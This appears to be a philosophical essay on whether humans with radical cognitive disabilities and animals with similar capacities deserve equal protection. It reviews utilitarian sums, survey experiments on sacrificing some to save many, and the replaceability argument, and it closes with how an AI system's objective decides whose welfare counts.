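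A utilitarian can agree with Thomas that the two kinds of suffering are equally bad, but not that a lack of consent always makes an experiment wrong, since the experiment may prevent more suffering than it causes. To oppose all such research, a utilitarian would have to show that its benefits are almost always too small or uncertain, or that a complete ban would work better than case-by-case decisions.

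### Nelson's appeal to a tragic harm

The third option requires a morally relevant difference between a human being and an animal with similar capacities. In *Animals, handicapped children and the tragedy of marginal cases*, whose title reflects the vocabulary of its time, Nelson (1988) proposes that the human being has suffered a severe harm and the animal has not. He argues that when a child is born with a radical cognitive disability, people grieve for the child as well as for the family, but nobody grieves at the birth of a healthy collie puppy, even if its potential is much the same.

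If the disability is genetic, it is hard to say what the harm consists of. If the child could not have existed with different genes, the disability has not left the child worse off than he or she would otherwise have been. Nelson considers two answers. The first is that something can harm people without making them worse off, as the philosopher Thomas Nagel thought of death and undiscovered slander. The second is that doctors might change how genes are expressed without changing which child exists, so this child's life could have gone differently. A rat, by contrast, could not have had a typical human life and still been the same rat. The second answer resembles Shelly Kagan's later idea of modal personhood and has some of the same problems.

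Nelson thinks that the harm calls for compassion, and that it would be strange to pity someone and then add to their burdens. In an epidemic that made painful research unavoidable, he would therefore use animals before humans with similar capacities. He concedes that a great enough need might still justify research on the humans, but argues that it would have to be greater than the need that would justify research on animals. He also does not think his argument shows that animals lack a right to life or to freedom from serious suffering.

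For a utilitarian, the past harm does not change how much the experiment would add to the subject's suffering. Nelson sees this difficulty and replies that compassion is a source of welfare, so people should avoid acts that weaken it. His argument then depends on how such acts affect other people's character. He also replies that justice forbids adding to the burdens of those who have already suffered, but a utilitarian does not accept this as a basic principle.

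The claim of harm is also disputed. If McMahan is right that a radical cognitive disability present since conception is not in itself a misfortune, Nelson's argument fails for people with such disabilities. The argument might also seem to favour a brain-damaged dog over a healthy one when researchers choose between them. Nelson answers that the disabled dog should be compared with a healthy member of a less capable species, but he does not work out what follows from this.

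### Fear, grief, mistakes and precedents

Utilitarians often reply that the table leaves out how killing a person for research would devastate relatives and frighten the public. Suppose grief subtracts 150 units and public fear subtracts 100. The net gain from killing the disabled person then falls from 270 to 20, which is less than the gain from using the monkey.

This protection depends on how many people find out and care. If the person has no relatives and the researchers keep the experiment secret, the net gain is 270 again. A larger benefit can also outweigh the grief and fear. If the treatment were worth 10,000 units instead of 1,000, using the disabled person would produce a net gain of 3,620 even after subtracting these, compared with 930 for using the monkey.

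Other people's fear gives especially little protection to people who have had a radical cognitive disability since birth. Most adults can worry about a future brain injury or about what might happen to their children, but they know they will never be in this group themselves. A programme restricted to this group might therefore cause less fear than one that took subjects at random, although the group's families and many other disabled people would have good reason to feel threatened.

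Another reply is that researchers could be wrong about a person's capacities, since bedside tests and brain recordings can miss them. This is a strong reason for caution, but its effect on a single calculation may be small. If there is a 10% chance that the disabled person would lose 300 units instead of 120, the expected loss rises by 18 units and the net gain is still 252. The risk of error matters more if researchers who need subjects tend to underestimate people's capacities. Even then, the reply does not help a person whose capacities are as limited as the researchers believe.

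Once a law allows experiments on one small group, it may also set a precedent that officials extend to others. O'Brien (2003), in *People with Cognitive Disabilities*, warns social workers that even the comparison with animals could reduce people's concern for those with severe cognitive disabilities, who have long been denigrated. A utilitarian should take such effects seriously, but the argument about precedent would no longer apply if a society could reliably stop at the first group.

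These defences all give some protection, but most of it depends on effects on others. The table already includes the person's own pain and lost future, which were not enough to rule out the experiment. Opponents of utilitarianism think the person's own claim should have ruled it out.

The same defences protect animals less. Few people would grieve for a laboratory monkey or fear being next themselves, although a pet dog has some protection because its owner loves it. But mistakes about capacities are at least as likely with animals as with people, so a utilitarian who cites the risk of mistakes to protect humans should also consider it for laboratory animals.

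### Hare's two levels of moral thinking

The philosopher R. M. Hare offered a more systematic defence in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He kept total welfare as the standard of right action but denied that people should normally calculate it before they act. In *Valuing humane lives in two-level utilitarianism*, Delon explains how Hare's theory works and how the philosopher Gary Varner applies it to animals.

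Hare describes two imaginary characters. The archangel has unlimited knowledge and no bias, and can always work out which act will produce the most welfare. The prole thinks so poorly that it does best to follow rules without question. Ordinary people are somewhere in between. They should usually follow firm rules, and feel guilty when they break them, because people who calculate make mistakes and favour themselves. In a calm moment, with enough time and information, they can ask whether following a different rule would do more good.

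A rule against experimenting on people without their consent is easy to defend if allowing exceptions would do more harm than good overall. Suppose a committee that can approve exceptions allows ten lethal experiments on people with radical cognitive disabilities. Each deprives its subject of 130 units of welfare, but only one produces a benefit, worth 400 units. Together the ten experiments lose 900 units, so a complete ban is better, even though the successful experiment was worthwhile on its own. If that success were worth 4,000 units, the ten would produce a net gain of 2,700, and the ban would be harder to defend on these figures. Side effects and the risk of abuse could still justify the ban.

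The theory does not by itself determine whom the rule covers. Varner divides animals into persons, who can tell a story about their own lives; near-persons, who have some sense of themselves over time; and merely sentient animals. He thinks persons should have protections resembling rights, and that people should respect the interests of the merely sentient and not kill them unnecessarily. If society applied these categories to individual humans, someone with a radical cognitive disability could fall outside the most protected group. A follower of Hare has a good practical reason not to do this, since a rule that covers every human is easier to follow and harder to abuse than one that requires a test of each individual's mind.

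Bernard Williams, a critic of utilitarianism, objected that people cannot combine the two levels. A carer who follows Hare's rules is supposed to see a disabled person as someone who must not be harmed, but in a calm moment to see this conviction as a device for producing welfare. Williams thought the conviction would not be stable once a person understood it this way.

Hare anticipated this objection in *Moral Thinking*, where he pointed out that a military commander can think about tactics, victory and the principles of the profession at the same time. The philosopher Dale Miller suggests that people can also alternate between the two kinds of thinking, because attitudes such as resentment and affection soon return after a period of detachment. This is psychologically plausible, since a nurse who reads a utilitarian defence of patients' rights does not stop caring about patients.

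So Hare can explain how people might protect others for their own sake, since people who have absorbed the rule will care about whoever it protects. But he cannot say that the protection is ultimately justified only for the sake of those protected. The rule exists because it produces more welfare overall, and an archangel who knew that breaking it would do more good would break it. Hare's theory should reassure critics who object to how utilitarians would behave, but not those who deny that the sacrifice could ever be right.

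Hare and Varner allow more flexible rules for animals, and both defend some humane farming, partly because they think a new animal can replace a slaughtered one. Delon argues that such rules are unlikely to work. He cites research in which people who had eaten dried beef attributed less of a mind to cows than people who had eaten nuts. In another study, people thought tree kangaroos were less sentient when researchers described them as food. A rule that requires respect for animals but also permits people to use them may therefore weaken that respect.

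If people who expect to benefit from human experiments are too biased to decide when to allow them, people who expect to benefit from animal experiments are probably biased too. A utilitarian who wants to ban all human experiments of this kind but let a committee approve animal experiments needs evidence that the committee would make better decisions about animals than about humans, or that banning animal research would sacrifice much larger benefits.

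### Utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people

Robert Nozick described a mixed position with the slogan "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". On this view, people have rights that forbid others to sacrifice them for the greater good, which philosophers call deontological constraints, while animals' interests count but may be outweighed. Nozick did not fully accept the position. He doubted that the constraints were absolute even for humans, and suggested that animals might have weaker ones.

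Other philosophers have found the position attractive. In *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, Kahane and Caviola (2022) quote Judith Jarvis Thomson's remark that it would be permissible to kill one chicken to save five. Kagan expects most people to feel the same about killing one rabbit to save five, but he rejects the mixed position. He argues that the capacities that might give people rights come in degrees, so animals should have weaker rights rather than none.

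Whether the position fully protects people with radical cognitive disabilities depends on what "people" means. If the word means all human beings, they are fully protected, but the position's defenders have to explain why species matters. If it means rational and autonomous beings, as in McMahan's division of morality into respect for persons and concern for interests, those who have never developed these capacities are subject to utilitarian reasoning. McMahan could add other reasons to protect them, such as duties to their relatives, but these would not give them the same rights.

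On the second reading, the mixed position could be worse for less capable beings than utilitarianism. Suppose that killing a typical adult, a disabled person or a monkey would save 100 lives. A utilitarian considers all three as possible victims, while a defender of the mixed position excludes the typical adult from the start, so the whole risk falls on the other two. Their interests still count fully in the calculation, but they lose the protection of sharing the risk with more powerful people, who might otherwise have had a reason to oppose such sacrifices.

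### Ten experiments on sacrificing a few to save many

Defenders of the mixed position often say that it matches ordinary moral opinion. Caviola, Kahane and colleagues (2020), in *Utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people?*, tested this claim in ten studies with 4,662 participants. They compared several views, including the four below.

| View | Kill some humans to save more humans | Kill some animals to save more animals | Kill some animals to save humans |
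|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Nozick's slogan | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |
| Equal constraints for all species | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Weighted constraints | Usually wrong | Somewhat wrong, depending on the species | Permissible |

The middle column, on killing animals to save others of the same species, matters most because it shows whether people think animals have any protection against being used. Killing animals to save humans is less informative, since any view that ranks humans above animals can allow it.

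In the first study, Caviola and colleagues told 905 Americans about a virus that would kill 100 individuals. The only way to develop a vaccine was to infect 10 healthy individuals of the same species, who would die. Each participant read about one species and rated the act from 1 (absolutely morally wrong) to 7 (absolutely morally right). The researchers then asked how many individuals the act would have to save to be right, and participants could answer that no number would be enough.

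| Species | Average rating | Said it would never be right | Median number that must be saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2.85 | 65% | 100 |
| Pandas | 4.33 | 34% | 50 |
| Dogs | 4.35 | 36% | 50 |
| Chimpanzees | 4.35 | 30% | 45 |
| Squirrels | 4.56 | 39% | 50 |
| Pigs | 4.85 | 25% | 50 |

Participants were much more willing to sacrifice animals than humans, but they did not treat animals as a utilitarian would. A utilitarian would kill 10 individuals to save 11 if all of them had equally good lives ahead. Participants who gave a number typically said that about 50 animals would have to be saved. Their answers may partly reflect the figure of 100 in the story, but that would not explain why a quarter of those asked about pigs said that no number would be enough.

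In another study, 603 people rated sacrificing humans, animals or objects such as paintings and chairs. The average ratings were 3.28 for humans, 4.70 for animals and 5.83 for objects. Across the studies, Caviola and colleagues found the strongest constraints for humans, followed by dogs, chimpanzees, pigs and objects. The differences between animals were small. In the first study, dogs and chimpanzees had the same average, and the only statistically significant differences were between pigs and dogs and between pigs and pandas.

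The results could reflect less aversion to harming animals, more concern for the number saved when the victims are animals, or both. A study of 124 people separated the two motives statistically. Participants were much less averse to harming animals than humans, but not significantly more concerned to save the larger number.

The researchers also looked for the pattern in behaviour. They told 208 Oxford students that a university project would carry out painful experiments on 50 healthy subjects to develop a medicine for thousands of others of the same species. Some students read that the subjects were human infants, and others that they were young pigs. The students could give part of their £3 payment to a group opposing the project. They gave an average of 52 pence for the infants and 21 pence for the pigs, and 38% wrote arguments to help the campaign for the infants, compared with 19%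 for the pigs. The students did not know until afterwards that the project was fictional.

Two further studies tested whether mental capacities explain the difference. In one, 103 participants judged whether to kill 10 chimpanzees to save 100, or 10 humans with severe cognitive impairments to save 100 others like them. The researchers described the chimpanzees as having greater cognitive capacities, but participants still thought it more wrong to sacrifice the humans. Kahane and Caviola report averages of 3.64 for the humans and 6.72 for the chimpanzees. If the study used the seven-point scale, the chimpanzee figures contain an error, because the reported standard deviation of 1.68 is too large for an average so close to 7.

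In the other study, 203 participants considered sacrificing either puppies with a very high capacity for pleasure and pain or patients who had permanently lost that capacity. The average rating was 3.80 for sacrificing the puppies and 3.10 for sacrificing the patients, meaning that participants thought it worse to sacrifice the patients. Beliefs about suffering and intelligence affected participants' judgements in the studies, but could not explain the whole difference between their judgements about humans and animals.

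These results count against the claim that most people accept Nozick's slogan. They fit weighted constraints better, although an average near the middle of the scale can hide opposing views. The wording of the questions also affects the answers. When the researchers asked short, abstract questions, 51.4% of participants said it would be right to kill 10 humans to save 100, and 80.3% said the same about pigs.

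### Whether bias undermines these intuitions

Kahane and Caviola do not think a survey can refute a moral theory. But if philosophers support the mixed position because it seems intuitive, evidence that most people do not share the intuition removes that support. Intuition would then better support weighted constraints. The studies do not, however, support Kagan's further view that the same pain matters more in a human than in an animal, because participants answered questions about killing and harming, not about the value of equal pains.

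Intuitions may also have unreliable causes. Among 257 participants, those who gave more weight to species membership also tended to express more racist attitudes (a correlation of 0.32) and more sexist attitudes (0.41). In a study of 224 adults and 249 children aged six to ten, 61% of adults would save one human rather than 100 dogs, while 71% of children would save the dogs, though the children rated the mental capacities of humans and animals much as the adults did. Kahane and Caviola suggest that people may learn to rank humans so far above animals partly to reconcile concern for animals with eating meat. They cite Jaquet's finding that meat-eaters endorsed more speciesist beliefs after reading ethical arguments against meat than after reading arguments about health.

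Kahane and Caviola conclude from this that the moral gap between humans and animals is probably much smaller than most people think. They consider it premature to draw the stronger conclusion that intuitions favouring humans have no authority, since morally relevant factors may shape those intuitions alongside self-interest and a concern with mere species membership.

Even this conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. Correlations of this size leave most of the variation in people's attitudes unexplained, and a belief can be correct even if prejudiced people are more likely to hold it. The results for children are also ambiguous, because children may have fewer biases than adults but may also understand less about what a human death means to the victim and to others.

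Correcting for a bias towards humans would not necessarily help everyone whom the utilitarian sum puts at risk. If participants protected people with severe cognitive impairments more than chimpanzees partly because of species membership, discounting it could mean protecting chimpanzees more or protecting those people less. Kahane and Caviola acknowledge that intuitions about the high moral status of such people may also need "to be downgraded". The experiments cannot show which change would be right. But if someone is surer that sacrificing the people is wrong than that sacrificing the chimpanzees is permissible, they have reason to protect the chimpanzees more.

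## Killing a being and replacing it with another

Hare and Varner's defence of humane farming relies on what philosophers call the replaceability argument. If it is sound, painlessly killing a happy animal makes things no worse overall, provided that an equally happy animal comes to exist as a result. The same reasoning could also apply to humans, and Peter Singer's attempts to say which beings it covers led to his most disputed claims about newborns and disabled people.

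### One hen in place of another

Suppose a hen would have two more years of life at +5 units of welfare a year. A farmer kills her painlessly and puts a new hen in her place. The new hen will also have two years at +5, and the farmer would not otherwise have bred her. The killing affects nobody else.

Utilitarians who hold the total view count every being who would exist as a result of an act, so the new hen's 10 units make up for the 10 that the first hen loses. Those who hold the prior-existence view count only beings who already exist or will exist whatever the farmer chooses. This leaves out the new hen, so nothing makes up for the first hen's loss.

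| What the farmer does | First hen | New hen | Total view | Prior-existence view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kills the hen without replacing her | −10 | none | −10 | −10 |
| Replaces her with an equally happy hen | −10 | +10 | 0 | −10 |
| Replaces her with a happier hen (+6 a year) | −10 | +12 | +2 | −10 |

On the total view, the farmer has no reason to spare the hen if her replacement would be equally happy, and ought to kill her if the replacement would be happier. R. G. Frey points out the second, stronger implication in *Comments on: Taking Life: Animals* (2011), an online discussion of Singer's work, and adds that it would also apply to human beings unless something sets them apart.

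The essayist Leslie Stephen used the argument against vegetarians in 1896, writing that the pig "has a stronger interest than anyone in the demand for bacon". Henry Salt, an early defender of animal rights, called this "the logic of the larder". He replied that someone who exists may be glad to have lived, but it makes no sense to compare existing with never existing. Singer agreed with Salt in 1975, but Derek Parfit influenced him to change his mind while he was writing *Practical Ethics* (Delon, 2016, *The Replaceability Argument in the Ethics of Animal Husbandry*).

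Parfit imagined two women. One is pregnant, and a pill with no side effects would prevent her child from having a significant disability. The other has a temporary condition that would give her child the same disability if she conceived now, but not if she waited three months. Most people think refusing the pill and refusing to wait would be equally wrong. Refusing the pill leaves the first woman's child worse off. But refusing to wait does not harm the second woman's child, who has a life worth living and would not otherwise have existed. In *Taking Life*, a chapter from the third edition of *Practical Ethics*, Singer (2011) infers that the welfare of the child she could have had by waiting must count, which brings us closer to the total view and to replaceability.

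Someone can think that the second woman should wait without accepting that a new life makes up for a death. In *Are animals – and persons – morally “replaceable”?* (*Ethics & Bioethics*, 2025), McMahan points out that the second woman will have one child whatever she decides, whereas replacing a being changes how many beings ever exist. McMahan compares saving a 20-year-old, who would then live to 80, with creating a new person who would live to 60. Both acts add 60 years of life, but it is hard to believe that we have equally strong reasons to do them.

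Even if the argument is sound, it justifies much less farming than Stephen supposed. Singer thinks that life in a factory farm is probably more of a burden than a benefit to the animal, so replacing one animal with another only adds to the suffering. The argument also has implications that most meat eaters would reject. If creating happy beings is good, then on the total view it could be better to replace nearly all humans with a much larger number of small, happy animals. If creating happy people is better than creating happy mice, most farmland should grow crops, because crops can feed more people than livestock can.

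### Why Singer thought that persons were irreplaceable

In the first edition of *Practical Ethics* (1979), Singer held that sentient beings without self-consciousness were replaceable but self-conscious beings (persons) were not. He tentatively suggested applying the total view to beings without self-consciousness and the prior-existence view to persons. *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* (1995) notes that he dropped this suggestion in the second edition (1993) because he had come to think that a single theory, preference utilitarianism, already distinguished the two groups.

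Preference utilitarians maximise the satisfaction of preferences. A being with no idea of its own future cannot prefer to go on living, so a painless death frustrates none of its preferences. Singer compares death for such a being to falling asleep. When it wakes from sleep, it is not aware of having existed before, so nothing would be different for it if another animal woke in its place. A person may want to finish a degree or have children, and someone else's birth does not satisfy those desires.

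The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart found a gap in this reasoning. If other people's preferences can outweigh a person's desire to live, he asked, why can't the preferences of a newly created person do so? Singer answered with what he called the debit view. A new preference is like a debit in a ledger, and satisfying it only cancels the debit. People do not make themselves thirsty just because they have plenty of water to drink. Suppose that killing someone frustrates preferences worth 10 units, and that a replacement would have equally strong preferences and satisfy them all:

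- If satisfied preferences are a gain, as Hart assumed: −10 + 10 = **0**
- On the debit view: −10 + (−10 + 10) = **−10**

But the debit view also implies that creating a very happy child is wrong, other things being equal, because nobody satisfies every desire, so every life leaves a small debit. To avoid this, Singer added a second kind of value in the third edition (2011). He compared a universe without sentient life to one whose people enjoy love, friendship, knowledge and beauty but die with some desires unsatisfied. He judged the second universe better and concluded that some things are good independently of anyone's preferences. He admitted that he had no clear way to weigh this value against the value of satisfying preferences.

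McMahan argues that this leaves Singer with a dilemma. If frustrating a preference is always worse than losing the other kind of value, creating people is still wrong, because everyone will have some frustrated preferences. If the other kind of value can outweigh frustrated preferences, then enough happy new people can outweigh one person's desire to live, and persons are replaceable after all.

McMahan also rejects the debit view itself. The view fits thirst, which matters only if the thirsty person is going to stay alive, but not desires that give people a reason to stay alive, such as the desire to raise a child. Everyone starts life without such desires, so if satisfying them only cancelled a debit, it could never make anyone's life positively good. This objection seems decisive against the debit view as a general account of desire, though people who value only the relief of suffering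 might accept the bleak conclusion.

In a reply to commentators, Singer claimed less for the debit view than his critics had feared. He agreed that credits can outweigh debits, and that the view does not rule out killing one being to make way for another with a much better life. He also accepted that foresight comes in degrees. The philosopher Lori Gruen had argued that a cow walking towards better grass wants something she must stay alive to get. Singer cited studies in which scrub jays seem to plan ahead, and concluded that killing an animal with some foresight is wrong, though less seriously wrong than killing a person. By this standard, even the hen in the table may not be fully replaceable.

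Singer later became a hedonist. In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), he and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek wrote that for a hedonist, self-awareness "is not intrinsically significant", a passage Zuolo quotes in *What's the Point of Self-consciousness?* (2016). Singer and de Lazari-Radek appealed instead to the familiar argument that killing causes grief and fear. Zuolo argues that this cannot rule out secret killings. According to Delon, persons are replaceable on this view too, though less easily, because their lives are richer and their deaths have more side effects.

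The change of theory mattered less than it might seem because, as McMahan observes, whether persons are replaceable depends mainly on whether the sum includes beings who might never exist, not on whether it counts pleasure or preferences. A hedonist who held the prior-existence view would consider every sentient being irreplaceable.

### Newborns and people with radical cognitive disabilities

Singer accepts that if animals at a certain mental level are replaceable, so are humans at a similar level. In *Taking Life*, he imagines parents ordering a clone of their child as a future organ donor. Technicians modify the embryo so that the clone's mind never develops beyond an infant's. The clone lives happily until surgeons kill it painlessly, and the money from its organs pays for another clone. Singer challenges meat eaters who rely on replaceability to say what is wrong with this without simply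 favouring their own species.

Newborns are not self-conscious either. In *Practical Ethics*, Singer argues that no newborn, disabled or not, has as strong a claim to life as a being that is aware of its own future. He suggests that a full right to life might begin a month after birth. *The Discordant Singer* (Alford, 2021) quotes his conclusion that "killing a disabled infant is not morally equivalent to killing a person" and that it is often not wrong at all. Singer says his claims about severely disabled infants also apply to older children and adults whose mental age has always been that of an infant.

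Singer's best-known example is a baby with haemophilia, whose life would be worth living. He assumes that the parents do not want the baby, that nobody will adopt it, and that they will have another child only if this one dies. Suppose the baby would have 300 units of welfare over a lifetime and the next child would have 350. If nobody else is affected, killing the baby and having the next child is better by 50 units on the total view and worse by 300 on the prior-existence view. The two views agree only when a baby's life would be too miserable to be worth living, in which case both favour a painless death unless the effects on others outweigh it.

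Singer argues that this is less strange than it sounds, because many people already accept abortion after a diagnosis of Down's syndrome when the parents plan to have another child instead. He does not think birth is a morally important line. He also complains that critics misrepresent the haemophilia passage, which he says describes what one form of utilitarianism implies and does not propose a public policy. Alford responds that Singer presents his ethics as a guide to practice. He also criticises Singer for not making clear whom the argument covers, since neither haemophilia nor Down's syndrome prevents self-awareness.

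On Singer's account, a baby with haemophilia is replaceable only because all newborns are, and will soon develop the self-consciousness that gives a person stronger protection, but someone with a radical cognitive disability would never gain that protection. On the total view, a disability matters only through its effects on welfare, and it would be equally permissible for parents to replace a healthy baby with a happier one.

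Harriet McBryde Johnson, a lawyer and disability activist who used a wheelchair, answered Singer from her own experience. She denied that a disability indicates whether someone's life will be better or worse than another person's in similar circumstances. She wrote that disabled people live with constraints nobody would choose but "build rich and satisfying lives within them". The ethicist Tom Koch argued that ideas of what is normal lead people to notice what disabled people lack, and to leave families to deal with the resulting disadvantages when society should.

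Singer replied that if disability were not a bad thing, doctors could again prescribe pregnant women thalidomide, a drug that caused severe disabilities. He also doubted that many wheelchair users would refuse a cure without side effects. Alford objects that Singer mocks Koch's position without addressing it. He adds that Singer offers no evidence for his suggestion that disabled people report being happy because they have lowered their expectations.

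The thalidomide reply gives a good reason to prevent disabilities, but it does not show that anyone may kill a disabled child. Justifying that also requires the claim that another child's life can make up for this child's death, which Johnson's answer does not address either. If she is right about disabled people's lives, the next child may be no happier, in which case the total view counts the killing as neither a gain nor a loss. A critic who thinks the killing is wrong for the baby's own sake therefore has to reject replaceability.

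Johnson's experience may also be a poor guide to lives very different from hers. Singer questioned why an articulate wheelchair user would represent people with profound intellectual disabilities better than an articulate person who can walk. Alford answers that experiencing stigma may give disabled people more insight and empathy. The philosopher Licia Carlson suggests also listening to people with mild intellectual disabilities. Listening to these groups might correct some mistakes about how people with radical cognitive disabilities fare, but it would not settle whether they are replaceable.

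### Leaving possible beings out of the sum

Tatjana Višak answers the argument by defending the prior-existence view for all sentient beings. Like Salt, she denies that anyone is better off existing than never existing, because a being that never exists has no welfare to compare. The new hen therefore gains nothing that could make up for the first hen's loss. Her view protects newborns and people with radical cognitive disabilities as well as hens, without requiring anyone to measure self-consciousness.

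But the prior-existence view also leaves out the misery of possible beings. Suppose a farmer is deciding whether to breed a hen for a cage, where she would live for two years at −5 a year. The view doesn't count her 10 units of suffering, because her existence depends on the decision. Her suffering counts once she exists, but by then it may be too late to prevent it, for instance if she has a painful genetic defect. Singer and McMahan reject the view for this reason.

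One could count miserable possible lives and ignore happy ones. This matches the common belief that people should not create a miserable child but need not create a happy one. Singer and Jim Mason wrote that sound explanations for the difference were "extraordinarily difficult to find".

Climate policy raises a related problem. Continuing to burn fossil fuels would change where people work and whom they meet, so different people would exist in a few centuries. Suppose their lives were worth living, but worse than the lives of the people who would have existed under a cleaner policy. The prior-existence view would then give us no reason to choose the cleaner policy for their sake.

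### Whether the new life is a consequence of the killing

Miguel, in *Against Animal Replaceability*, tries to block the argument without giving up the total view. He argues that a good outcome can justify an act only if the act brings it about. In 2017, a lynx escaped from a Welsh animal park and was shot dead. If another lynx at the park had given birth just afterwards, the cub's happy life would not have justified the shooting, because the cub would have existed anyway.

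Miguel then argues that killing a hen does not by itself bring about a new hen's life, because someone also has to breed the new hen and care for her. He proposes that a consequence of a whole sequence of actions is not a consequence of any single action in it. The new hen's 10 units would then be a consequence of the sequence but not of the killing, which would count as a loss of 10.

To support this rule, Miguel imagines that you save someone's life and that another person then commits a murder, having resolved to do so if you succeeded. It would be odd if the murder made your rescue wrong. But the rule excludes too much. Suppose a patient needs two painful injections, and neither works without the other. The cure is a consequence of the two together, so under Miguel's rule each injection causes only pain and a doctor should give neither.

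A farmer could also ask whether the whole plan of killing and replacing is right. Miguel acknowledges that utilitarians who evaluate sequences of actions might have to accept replaceability. He replies that they would need to explain how the value of a sequence affects the rightness of the acts in it, and that nobody can choose a sequence that depends on other people's decisions. That reply is weak against a farmer who both kills and breeds the animals.

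### Ties to one's own future

McMahan rejects Singer's arguments but thinks some beings are replaceable. He holds that how strong an individual's present interest in a future benefit is depends on how good the benefit would be and how closely the individual's mind now is connected to its mind later, for example through memories and plans. He calls these time-relative interests. A newborn has many good years ahead but almost no psychological connection to them, so its present interest in living to enjoy them is weak.

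Some interest remains, because the same mind will continue. McMahan borrows a case from Bernard Williams to show this. Suppose you will lose all your memories, beliefs and character traits over the next hour but stay conscious, and someone will then torture you. It still seems rational to fear the torture.

McMahan also thinks there is a reason to create happy individuals, but a weaker one than the reason to give an existing individual an equally large benefit in which it has a strong interest. He gives no numbers. Suppose we multiply each victim's lost welfare by the strength of its ties to the future, and count a new individual's welfare at a fifth of its value.

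| Victim | Welfare lost | Strength of ties | Reason not to kill | Reason to create one replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hen | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 × 0.2 = 2 |
| Newborn | 300 | 0.1 | 30 | 350 × 0.2 = 70 |
| Typical adult | 200 | 0.9 | 180 | 350 × 0.2 = 70 |

On these figures, the hen and the newborn are replaceable but the adult is not. But three replacements for the adult would count for 210, which is more than 180. McMahan gives this problem of numbers as one of his reasons for rejecting utilitarianism. He adds constraints against killing that are stronger for individuals with a higher moral status. He thinks these constraints protect persons in every realistic case but protect newborns and many animals only weakly.

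This account would give varied results for people with radical cognitive disabilities. Someone who recognises relatives, remembers routines and looks forward to outings has much closer ties to their own future than a newborn does, even without a concept of self. Their interest in living could still be weaker than a typical adult's, and so could the constraint against killing them. A utilitarian who counts future welfare in full cannot adopt the account as it stands, because it discounts the victim's future enjoyment when their present ties to that future are weak.

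### A minimum level for new lives

Critical-level utilitarians subtract a fixed amount, the critical level, from each individual's lifetime welfare before adding up the results. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) explains that if the level is above zero, creating a life that is only just worth living makes things worse. Creating a life exactly at the level makes no difference.

Suppose that the critical level is 4 and that the first hen has already had one year at +5.

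- If she lives, the sum contains one life: 15 − 4 = **11**.
- If the farmer replaces her, it contains two: (5 − 4) + (10 − 4) = **7**.

Replacing the hen is worse by exactly the critical level, because the same amount of welfare is spread over two lives. Killing her would still be justified if the new hen had more than 14 units of welfare, and the same formula applies to persons.

It is also unclear where to set the critical level when the sum includes different species. Williamson (2021), in *A New Argument Against Critical-Level Utilitarianism*, argues that a universal level and a separate level for each species both lead to implausible results. With a universal level of 100, every happy hen would make the world worse, and so might a happy person whose disability kept their lifetime welfare below 100. With a level of 4 for hens and 100 for humans, creating a hen with 5 units of welfare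 would be good, while creating a human with 90 would be bad. Williamson also argues against setting a separate level for each individual.

In *Pigs and Guinea Pigs* (1992), the economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson, who have defended critical levels, studied farming and research on the assumption that animals' welfare and numbers both count. They found that even where using animals is acceptable, an unregulated market produces too many food animals and research that relies too heavily on animals. They concluded that farm animals need "bills of rights" and that laboratories need standards. According to *The Dog That Doesn't Bark* (Boyle 2008), Blackorby and Donaldson thought that using animals for food or cosmetic testing would probably be hard to justify.

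In *The Animal-Welfare Levy*, Espinosa and Treich (2024) calculate how a government should tax or subsidise meat if animals' welfare counts. On the total view, the government should tax each animal whose lifetime welfare is negative and subsidise each one whose lifetime welfare is positive, by the value of that welfare. A life worth −3 euros, for example, calls for a tax of 3 euros. With a positive critical level, the tax is higher or the subsidy lower. Espinosa and Treich used French data, and estimated how intensely animals feel from their neuron counts. They found that the tax on chicken and pork from standard farms could exceed 50 euros per kilogram, while cows from beef herds would earn a subsidy. On these estimates, the replaceability argument might justify eating some beef but not standard chicken or pork.

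## Deciding whose interests an optimising AI system serves

A farmer who believes that hens are replaceable may still spare one out of habit or pity, but an optimiser selects actions solely to maximise a stated objective. Whoever writes that objective has to decide in advance which beings count, how to measure their welfare and how to combine the results, although utilitarians still disagree about all three.

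### A missing being has a weight of zero

Suppose a system controls the fans in a poultry shed. Running them for a week costs €100 and spares the hens 400 units of suffering. The system maximises profit in euros plus *w* times the hens' welfare.

- If *w* is 0.3, the fans are worth 0.3 × 400 = 120, so the system runs them.
- If *w* is 0.2, they are worth 80, so it turns them off, but it would run them if they cost €79.
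- If *w* is 0, it turns them off even if they cost one cent.

A designer who leaves hens out of the objective has in practice set *w* to 0, even if they meant to take no position. The system might still run the fans if overheated hens laid fewer eggs, but only while revenue from the extra eggs covered the cost of the electricity.

Robots already manage livestock in some places. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) warns that robots that learn their values only from people could continue the abuse of farm animals, or worsen it if managers' callousness replaced farmhands' empathy. Robots that also learned values from the animals might treat them better without producing less food, though in an extreme case they might set the animals free.

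Baum argues that designers cannot settle who counts by choosing to "let the AI figure it out", as some hope to do with an intelligent enough system, because any process for deciding this has to start from somebody's views. He compares this to women in the United States, who first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Similarly, a system that starts from human views may conclude that hens matter, but the hens' interests have no direct influence on that conclusion.

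### Standing, measurement and aggregation

Baum separates three choices that designers have to make. He is mainly concerned with systems that follow the combined ethical views of a society, so for him a being has standing if its values count. Designers face the same three choices with a utilitarian objective, but it counts welfare instead of values. This matters for a hen, who can suffer but has no ethical views.

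| Choice | What the designer decides | How a less capable being can lose out |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Who counts | The objective omits the being |
| Measurement | How the system learns what is good for each being | The system relies on votes, purchases or answers that the being cannot give |
| Aggregation | How the system combines the results | The being gets a low weight, or others outvote it |

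Baum illustrates standing with self-driving cars, whose energy use per mile can vary by 13% depending on how they drive. If a car learns only from its occupants, it may drive faster and pollute more, because people outside have no say. He thinks excluding children, who usually cannot vote, may do limited harm as long as their parents have standing. That argument is less reassuring for people with radical cognitive disabilities, some of whom have outlived their parents.

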